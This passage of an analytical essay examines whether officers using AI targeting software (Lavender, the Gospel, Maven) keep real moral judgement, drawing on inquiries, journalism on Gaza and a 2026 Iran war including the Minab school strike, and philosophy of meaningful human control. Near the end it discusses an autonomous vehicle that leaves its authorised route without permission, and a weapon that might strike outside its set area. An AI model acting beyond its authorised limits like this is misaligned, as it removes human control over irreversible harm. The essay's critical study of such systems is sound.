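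None of these experiments was designed to measure errors of omission. Participants in the aircraft task could correct an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people missed when the AI gave none. Salatino and colleagues mention a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people detected few of the failures of highly reliable automation. For targeting software, omissions may be the more serious problem, because so much never reaches the officer's screen.

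The experiments also allowed fewer choices than an officer has. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) criticises earlier research on robots' moral advice for relying on brief encounters and dilemmas with only two answers. In a real headquarters, an officer who doubts a recommendation may be able to ask for another drone flight, call an analyst or wait until morning. A task with two answers leaves out these normal ways of resisting bad advice. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments also formed an opinion before they heard the machine's, whereas an officer usually first learns of a target from a recommendation.

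Even a strong tendency to defer would not show that people had stopped acting as moral agents. Someone may follow a program because she wants to spare civilians and thinks it identifies them more accurately than she does. The participants who followed the robot still responded to reasons to some extent, as Fischer and Ravizza's test requires. They changed their judgements less often when they were surer of what they had seen, and they were less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

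People who resist the software's advice do not necessarily have good judgement. The software's labels did not noticeably sway the Australian cadets, but the cadets still seem to have fired at many people carrying cameras.

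## How much time for deliberation is left in current wars?

People in those experiments had only seconds because the researchers set that limit. In a war, an officer's time depends on how fast the target moves, how many targets her headquarters handles in a day and how many people are available to check them. Official inquiries reconstructed two older cases in detail, but most of the public evidence about Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous insiders, journalists and armed forces that reject the accusations.

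### A warship and a missile battery

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

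The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew told Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The inquiry thought that stress and fixation on the task might have led them to distort what they saw. The evidence against firing was on board, and a few more minutes might have allowed someone to compare the reports with the consoles.

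Patriot crews had even less time in the two accidents of 2003. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that category were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire.

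Ten days later, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. In those conditions, even software that rarely makes mistakes can produce more false alarms than real ones. Rapid automatic fire made sense against a barrage of missiles but much less with so many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board recommended giving operators more control.

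These inquiries deserve more weight than anything published about Gaza or Iran because the investigators had military records, though the Navy was investigating its own ship. They show that seconds or minutes of confusion can kill people even when the technology is old. They provide little evidence about planned strikes on buildings, where the people deciding whether to strike don't face an imminent missile attack.

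### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members.

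One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. According to the article, the army had earlier examined a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

What an officer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. Suppose the program marks a male aid worker because he uses a phone that once belonged to a fighter. An officer who checks only the target's sex will approve him, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake, and the check would have removed hardly any of the men among them. This estimate is only an illustration, because the list changed during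 the war and nobody has published the sample behind the error rate.

The Gospel, another Israeli program, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that year that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day. He was praising the system, so he may have exaggerated its output, but he had no reason to invent a pace that critics would later use to criticize the army.

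The Israeli military denied the central claims about Lavender. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This conflicts with the testimony about what the program does more than with the testimony about how long reviews took, since an officer under pressure could spend only 20 seconds on a required independent examination. Logs showing when officers opened and approved each file could settle how long the reviews took, but the military has not released any.

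Later findings support parts of the account. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war and let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike on an ordinary fighter. The report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Abraham's sources had described similar numbers, which makes those sources more credible in general. A United Nations special committee also criticised AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight" in November 2024, but such bodies relied heavily on published reports, so its criticism is weak independent confirmation.

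The 20-second figure rests on the accounts of a few insiders. It concerns strikes on suspected junior fighters, mainly in the first weeks of the war, and shouldn't be read as the average for all Israeli strikes. For the strikes it covers, 20 seconds left no realistic opportunity to weigh anything.

### Maven in the war against Iran

American officers first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven in 2024. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February that year. The chief technology officer of Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, then said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in 2024, is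 the first publicly known victim of a strike for which a military acknowledged such help.

Two years later, Central Command used the software on a much larger scale against Iran. In an interview with Hendrix, Manson says that, according to Central Command, AI sometimes cuts processes from hours or days to seconds. She also points out that hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours did not necessarily require AI.

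In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven takes in more than 179 streams of data and could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. She has reported on Maven for years and has had good access to the people who built it, but the figures describe what the system could do, and the short published account doesn't define "process".

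She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This resembles the deference that some laboratory studies found. But she gives no date, place or war, and doesn't say whether he was approving strikes or only passing detections to someone who would examine them. Accepting detections quickly may be harmless if someone then reviews them carefully and doesn't assume that the targeter has already checked them.

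The role of language models is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A point of interest can later become a target, so part of the disagreement may be about wording. These reports are not enough evidence to claim that a chatbot chose the targets.

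Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A Pentagon official added that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. Neither statement specifies how long anyone looks at a target. The department's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

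### Minutes per target

Manson's figures could mean that reviewers have less than 15 minutes for each target. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes a day between them. That allows about 14 minutes per target if they have to review 1,000 targets, and just under three if they have to review 5,000.

The number of people who review targets at Central Command is not public, but 20 is a plausible size for a small team. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With 2,000 people on the same shifts, 1,000 targets a day would leave 24 hours of staff time for each. But many people in the older cell were searching through reports and copying data, so it didn't spend 24 hours judging each target.

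Fourteen minutes per target is the most time that 20 reviewers could give on average. The figure leaves out meals, briefings, waiting for files to load and fatigue late in a long shift. It also combines everyone's work on a target, so if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander share the time equally, each has less than five minutes. Targets also don't arrive evenly. If half of the day's targets come in during two hours, most of those files will wait or get only a quick look.

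An article in War on the Rocks, a journal on defence and strategy, divides a day by 1,000 strikes and arrives at a lower figure of about 86 seconds per decision. This would be right only if every strike had to go through one commander working around the clock. With 20 people on two shifts, ten are on duty at a time, so each can spend ten times as long on a decision, or the same 14 minutes.

Processing a target is also different from striking it, so a figure of 5,000 targets processed may include duplicates, targets that staff rejected and targets they kept for later. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the 20 reviewers had looked only at those, each target would have received about 42 minutes on average. On the first day, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, the average would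 have been 14 minutes at most.

A day's strike count doesn't measure how much deliberation went into each strike, because reviewers may have examined a fixed building months earlier. For some targets, a three-minute check could follow years of work, but three minutes will seldom be enough to discover errors in that work.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how badly that can go. The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Corps's navy still used buildings on the same block. By 2017 the school had walls and separate entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

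*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and more than two dozen other people. According to the officials, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was concentrating on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. That may help explain why the entry stayed out of date.

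In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and compare them with an operation's aims, but much of that work now took several minutes.

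On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Some other counts are higher.

The first detailed reports about the cause blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that staff had compiled over decades and military lawyers reviewed. People would also have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who saw no older images had little reason to doubt the list. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error,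 since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, and the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

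These accounts are compatible. People made the mistaken entry and failed to correct it, and the software may have done what its contract required. But if staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the information was current, they made an error of omission, which the experiments on deference did not measure. In that case, "humans, not AI" is too simple, because part of their mistake was expecting the AI to warn them.

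Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. These specialists might have been another safeguard, but none of them reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and included mapping the civilian surroundings and looking for less dangerous ways to strike. Bloomberg does not claim that a review would have caught the mistake.

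The officials' account deserves more weight than the March reports because it is detailed and comes from people close to the evidence. But it is a leak, and the officials could share only part of what they knew. Some of them may also have wanted to draw attention to cuts they opposed. Palantir and Hegseth have obvious reasons to place the blame elsewhere.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran has published the only official finding so far. In September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that American forces had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior commander was at the site, had not verified it adequately and had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian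 building. It called this recklessness, which is worse than negligence because the attackers would have known of the risk. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and outsiders can't easily check what the mission says about the attackers' knowledge while the Pentagon keeps its findings secret.

Hegseth promised in March to share the truth once the military had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that his advisers wanted to delay its release. Both chambers of Congress were drafting provisions to compel publication. As of 22 November, the military had still not given an official cause for the strike, according to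 the Russian news site 72news.ru's summary of an article in *The Atlantic*.

The Minab case only partly supports Schwarz's argument about time. The analyst's note went unread for more than six years even though nobody was in a hurry, so slower targeting alone would not have corrected the database. Haste was probably harmful at the end, when someone with more time and a recent satellite image might have noticed the football pitch.

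### Can software buy time?

Defenders of targeting software argue that it gives officers more time to think, because it takes over tedious work and leaves them the difficult cases. Part of this is hard to dispute, since copying coordinates from one program to another requires no moral judgment. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

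Officers may not get to keep the time that this saves. Before the attack on Iran, Maven shortened not only clerical work but also the assessment of whether targets served the purpose of the operation. The inquiry's officials described having less time to finalise targets and fewer people to check for civilians. The headquarters seems to have used the time that the software saved to meet a deadline for more than 1,000 strikes.

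It would be better to have software sort targets into easy and hard ones. Suppose it processes 5,000 in a day and sends 200 difficult ones to the 20 reviewers. Each of those 200 gets 72 minutes of staff time instead of three. Nobody checks the other 4,800, so if 1% of them are wrong, 48 mistaken targets pass through that day. The arrangement works only if the software recognises which targets are difficult. The compound in Minab would have looked easy because it was fixed and had been in the database for years.

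Software can also be used to find reasons against a strike. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence again and flag anything that would disqualify a target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The source was anonymous and gave no numbers, but the claim is plausible, since even checking targets against public maps, as some targeting experts proposed, would have had a fair chance of finding the school.

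An article in *War on the Rocks* suggests going further and using AI as a permanent critic that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. But it notes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saves. Too many warnings would again leave reviewers only a few minutes for each, and too few would lead them to trust any recommendation that came without one, as some staff at Central Command apparently did. The critic also can't replace human judgement about whether a lawful attack is worth its consequences. In the article's hypothetical example, a commander can be struck legally while he is quietly negotiating a ceasefire. Software might remind officers of the talks, but they would still need time to decide how much the talks matter.

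The evidence that software gives people more time to deliberate mostly describes what an army could do with it. I found no public measurement showing that reviewers spent longer on hard cases after they received such a system. A study of strikes in Somalia tries to measure whether faster targeting kills fewer civilians, which is a separate question.

### Who sets the pace?

The Vincennes and Patriot crews had the least choice about how quickly to decide, since a real attack would have reached them within minutes. Even so, earlier decisions had shortened the time available. Admiral William Crowe, the highest-ranking American officer in 1988, acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The Patriot crews had been trained to fire early. Once the software sounded an alarm, though, the crews could not have taken an extra hour to decide.

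The junior fighters on Lavender's list were rarely about to attack anyone when the army bombed their homes. Abraham's sources said their superiors pressed them for more targets as the list ran short. A fighter who was home one night might be elsewhere the next week, so the army could miss its chance by waiting, but the pressure to approve him as a target within 20 seconds came from the Israeli army itself.

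Iran falls between these cases. The United States chose when to start the campaign, and a building could not move before it was struck. Planners still had a military reason to hit many targets at once, because Iran could launch missiles or move its commanders once it knew it was under attack. That need for speed explains why reviews during the first hours of a war will be short. It is a much weaker reason to rush the review of fixed sites, since staff could have checked them in the preceding weeks and planners could have left out any that nobody had checked.

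Some supporters of faster targeting argue that rivals will automate anyway and that a slower army will lose. *War on the Rocks* calls this argument incomplete but not necessarily wrong. In the Iran war, however, the officials who described the Minab inquiry attributed the urgency to the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a country chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can risk not doing so.

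The White House's figures also suggest that the software doesn't set the pace by itself. If American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, they averaged about 320 a day over the next 37, while the same system could reportedly process thousands. Commanders may have run out of good targets or weapons, or chosen to be more careful. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command before the war, said that it had built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". Commanders can choose to use less of that capacity, at least against targets that will still be there the next day.

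## Can people do their deliberating before the system runs?

Commanders who decide how many targets to strike in a day also decide how much time their officers have for each one. They could also make room for judgement by thinking before the system starts and letting it run only within limits they have considered. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who sets up her shot, senses the wind and releases during a lull. She can't steer the arrow in flight, but few people would deny that she controls it.

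If this is right, an operator's two minutes at the screen matter much less. The important question is whether somebody judged well beforehand.

### Limits in place of supervision

Wood defends this view for weapons whose actions nobody can approve or override once they are running. He points out that soldiers already plant anti-tank mines and fire long-range artillery, and that we don't usually think they lose control of these weapons by releasing them. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

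A weapon's hardware imposes some limits. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The people who launch it can also restrict the area it searches, set a time for it to switch off, and specify what it may treat as a target. They can require several sensors to agree, for example, or give it a list of markings it must never attack.

Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still out. If she expects both tanks and bulldozers, she can use a version that also has a camera and require the camera to confirm each target.

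Wood attaches conditions to his argument. The commander must know the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, because launching it is not enough for control. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that armed forces act in good faith.

Knowing a weapon that well is harder than the tank example suggests. A weapon's tendency to confuse tanks with bulldozers is easy to describe once someone has found it, but a change of scenery can cause failures that are hard to foresee, as it did in Shaya's radar tests.

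### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a different test, which extends guidance control from a single person to people and machines working together. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. A system that met this condition would detect children at a target and, if their presence gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, would change its behaviour accordingly.

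Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. If this understanding is split between people, the condition can fail without anyone meaning harm. For example, programmers may know the software's weaknesses but leave the moral decisions to commanders, while the commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the software.

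They conclude that current robotic weapons would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, because these weapons can't follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt well enough to morally important details.

Wood objects that people control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it turns the heating on and off without him. One day he expects a colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives him a moral reason to raise the temperature that the thermostat can't respond to. If he forgets to change the setting, he has let his colleague down, but he hasn't lost control of the thermostat.

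To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon, Wood imagines a "smart" one that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him, in ways he can't easily follow. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Even if he could change the settings only early in the morning, he would still regard the thermostat as under his control and the mistake as his own. He adds that the law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons, because weapons aren't expected to make decisions.

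Wood is right if tracking means that the weapon itself has to understand proportionality, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system, including its operators. They even accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law has it under control, because it responds to her bad reasons. They also say that people can improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, such as by giving driverless cars separate lanes. Choosing an empty stretch of desert simplifies a weapon's surroundings in a similar way, so their view is closer to Wood's than his objection suggests.

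They still differ about what happens if the facts change after launch. Imagine a bus full of refugees enters the area while the weapon is searching. The commander would stop the attack if she could, but neither she nor the weapon can respond to the bus. Wood would say that she controls the weapon but not every outcome. Under the tracking condition, the inability to respond is a loss of control, which seems a better description of her situation. A thrown grenade also can't respond to new facts, but only for a few seconds, so the length of time during which nobody can respond matters a great deal.

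### What the person is there to do

The disagreement about control is easier to settle if we know what we want the person to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, identify three roles:

- As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches, which a person would easily notice.
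- As an "accountability attractor", the person makes it legally possible to hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that moral agents, not machines, decide about people's lives, bodies and property.

For the last role, Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful that no human has chosen whether an autonomous weapon's victim lives or dies.

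Careful planning could do much to fulfill the roles of accountability and moral agency, because the attack may carry out a decision that the commander made and can answer for. It does much less for the fail-safe role. She can anticipate some mistakes, but once the weapon is out of contact she can't catch one she didn't anticipate.

This is partly why Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a Dutch government proposal that control at the planning stage is enough. They think such control may suit fixed targets known in advance, but not targets that appear unexpectedly. By default, they want a person to select every target, either alone or from alternatives that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as letting a defence system shoot down incoming shells while a person supervises and can stop it. Limits on area and time are enough by themselves only if they are tight enough that people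 can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human.

Their borderline case is the British Brimstone missile, which has a mode in which the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds a target inside it. The missile can't circle and wait, so the operator must already believe the box contains a valid target. Even so, they see a missing link, because the missile, not the operator, selects the target. They have no such objection to a volley of missiles launched at "that specific line of enemy tanks", even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The Royal Air Force once had a version of Brimstone that worked only autonomously. It didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force asked for a modification that let a person select the target.

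### A radar weapon over an empty area

A commander launches a drone over a stretch of desert. For thirty minutes it will attack anything that emits the signal of one type of enemy air-defence radar, and she can't recall it. She has checked that nobody lives in the area and that no civilian radar there uses a similar signal.

Israel's Harpy NG works similarly but can search for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that during this time civilians may appear, or the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. A thirty-minute limit makes this much less of a problem. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour and 540 km in nine hours. If the commander knows there are no civilians within 30 km of the area, she can be fairly sure that none will drive into it before the drone switches off. To be equally sure for nine hours, she would need the same knowledge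 about a region larger than France.

Wood's description fits this case well. The drone doesn't have to judge whether somebody is a civilian or whether the harm would be excessive, because the commander already made those judgements by choosing the place, time and signal, possibly over several days. An operator who had to approve the attack in its twentieth minute might see only a matching signal, so the approval would add little.

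But soldiers operate the radar, and the commander can't hold back if they try to surrender. She also can't spare them out of pity, as Leveringhaus's sniper could spare the enemy cook. Whether she decided anything about these particular soldiers depends on what she knew. If she had watched three radars there for a week and wanted them destroyed, her order resembles the one to destroy a specific line of tanks. If she only suspected that a radar might appear, it resembles the kill box, even though the drone does the same thing in both cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figure for how tight the limits must be, so it is unclear whether they would accept thirty minutes.

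### A list of names

In a hypothetical headquarters, software proposes forty people every morning as members of an armed group. Each entry has a name, a photograph, an address and a score. An officer approves or rejects each one, and crews strike the people she approves.

Wood would probably consider this less cautious than the drone, although the usual classification ranks it as much more cautious because a human is in the loop for every strike. He calls a system "will-extending" if a person settles on an aim and uses the machine to achieve it, and "will-offloading" if a person lets the machine's output replace their own judgement. Decision-support systems are his prime example of will-offloading, because armies build them to take over part of the assessment. He thinks someone who simply defers to such a system is no longer acting as a moral being, even though every strike needs her approval.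 *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a similar case, in which an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, and so exercises "little, if any, judgment".

The list does seem to reverse the roles in the desert case, where the commander supplied the aim and the drone carried it out. With the list, the aim of killing a particular man comes from the software, and the officer and the crew carry it out.

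A senior officer also set the software's parameters by deciding what kind of people it should look for, just as the commander chose a radar signal. Wood argues that the two cases still differ in kind. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows that she will soon be unable to control it, so she has to consider the whole engagement first. With decision support, the recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterwards.

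This answer is not fully convincing. A hurried commander can launch a drone with yesterday's settings and hardly think. The machine also fills in the details in both cases. In one of Wood's own examples, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14, and the weapon finds the individual vehicles.

A more important difference is how much judgment remains after someone has set the rule. A sensor can determine whether an object is emitting a certain radar signal, but deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group requires interpreting his phone records, acquaintances and habits, and the software's score is one such interpretation. The senior officer who asked for a list of members may never have decided what should count as evidence of membership. If so, the engineers' choices and the training data determined what counted.

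The list also makes it easy for people to rely on one another's thinking. The senior officer may set loose criteria because someone else will check each name, and the officer who does the checking may assume the criteria were strict. The drone's commander chose the limits and gave the order herself, so she has less opportunity to leave the thinking to someone else.

Decision support needn't work like this. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether it makes someone a better judge, and he presents his distinction as only a first sketch. If the officer had followed the head of a rocket unit for months, she might ask the same software which of six houses he was using. The aim would be hers, and the software would help her achieve it. But when the software's suggestion is the first reason anyone has had to consider killing the man, the aim comes from the software and she helps achieve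 it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules support this distinction. For planned attacks, they would let a program select targets for an operator to approve, because people have already made the targeting decisions and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. But people have not yet made that decision about someone the software has just named as a target.

### Is a general rule a judgement about this person?

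Even in the desert, the commander made a rule about radars and never considered the individual soldiers who would die. Critics such as Sparrow would say that a rule about a class of targets can't replace a decision about a person.

Wood could answer that the weapon didn't decide anything either. He denies that machines make decisions, and says that every vehicle the weapon attacks in grid square D-14 is a target because the soldier wanted to destroy the vehicles there. This shows that the attack came from a human decision, but not that anyone thought about the people inside the vehicles.

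Wood's comparison with a grenade is a better answer. Enemies are firing from a building, and a soldier who can't fire back effectively throws a grenade inside. He doesn't know who they are, and he accepts some risk that civilians are there too. Wood thinks the soldier plainly controls the grenade. If killing always required considering the individual, much ordinary combat would be wrong, including most artillery fire. The law generally lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, so a general rule may already include every reason a soldier in a trench would have had.

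But the soldier with the grenade judges one building at one moment, and the explosion follows within seconds. A rule that applies for hours may cover people who weren't there when the commander made it. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's proposal that a commander controls an outcome if her order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it wouldn't happen without the order. They point out that she must then be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She can be confident of that for half an hour in an empty desert, but not for a day in a town where soldiers and machines on both sides are reacting to each other.

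A general rule therefore amounts to a judgement about the people it covers only as far as she can foresee who they will be and what they will be doing. Such a rule is enough for the radar crew, though it leaves no room for mercy. But a rule that members of the group may be attacked doesn't settle whether a man on the list of names is a member or whether his children are at home, so someone has to look at his case.

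### Can an organisation deliberate for the officer?

The officer with the list works in a large organisation, and others in it may have done some of the thinking for her. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has developed this point most fully. In a 2018 article for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, she questions whether someone who directly operates a manned weapon has the meaningful control that people expect, and examines a targeting mission to find out.

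When a pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, other people have already done much of the deliberating. Before he took off, analysts identified the building, planners chose the bomb and a lawyer reviewed the attack. He may know less about the target than any of them. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes from military practice that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role. Wood cites her work to support the point that procedures and constraints have always made control complex and sometimes distributed.

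An organisation can divide deliberation among its members only if some of them deliberate. The pilot can reasonably rely on the others because they examined the building. When software has done the analysts' work and the officer has a minute for each name, she may have very little human judgement to rely on.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Before deploying an autonomous system, commanders would write "advance control directives" that specify what it may do in various situations, much as patients write instructions about their future medical care. This is close to Wood's idea of fixed limits.

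Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase more loosely. They start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates an operation's purpose and intended result and let them work out how to achieve it. They want commanders to direct machines in a similar way, and they base accountability on the whole unit's controls and norms more than on one person's ability to override the machine.

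They illustrate this with a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander compares three routes, chooses one partly hidden by trees, and tells the vehicle to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves it when she receives the news partway through.

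Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is, since waiting could have killed the soldier. In an attack, though, a weapon that lost contact might strike outside the area the commander had set because its software calculated that her purpose justified it, and she couldn't undo the strike by disapproving of it later. Wood's argument works because the limits hold even when nobody is watching. Mission command allows subordinates to depart from instructions because they can understand the commander's reasons, and a human subordinate can also see that following the plan would now be wrong.

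Erskine helps to explain why a machine can't fill that position. She argues that a moral agent must be able to reflect on its reasons and revise them, and that current machines lack this "reflexive autonomy". Some organisations do have it, in her view. An organisation qualifies as a moral agent if it meets these conditions:

- It has an identity beyond that of its individual members, and the identity lasts over time.
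- Its decision-making structure can commit it to a policy that differs from what some or all of its members think, and lets it reflect on its reasons.
- It has ways of putting its decisions into practice.
- It conceives of itself as a unit.

Most states can deliberate before a system runs, because they can gather more information than any individual can, examine the effects of their actions and change their rules. A defence ministry could spend a year considering whether software should propose people as targets at all, a moral decision that no officer on a night shift can make properly.

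But an institution's judgement can't replace the officer's. Erskine holds that waging war is necessarily a corporate act, yet individuals remain responsible for their own contributions to it. An institution deliberates well only if what its members know reaches the people who decide, and the analyst's note about the school in Minab didn't reach them. Even if a ministry deliberates carefully for a year, it can't consider in advance the man whose name appeared on the list this morning.

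## Can training, design and rules preserve moral judgement?

Officers who approve AI-generated target lists need both time and skill to consider each person named. After years of approving such lists, they may have less of that skill than when they started. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling. If it happens, giving officers more time will help only partly, because they may no longer know how to use it.

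### How the skill could fade

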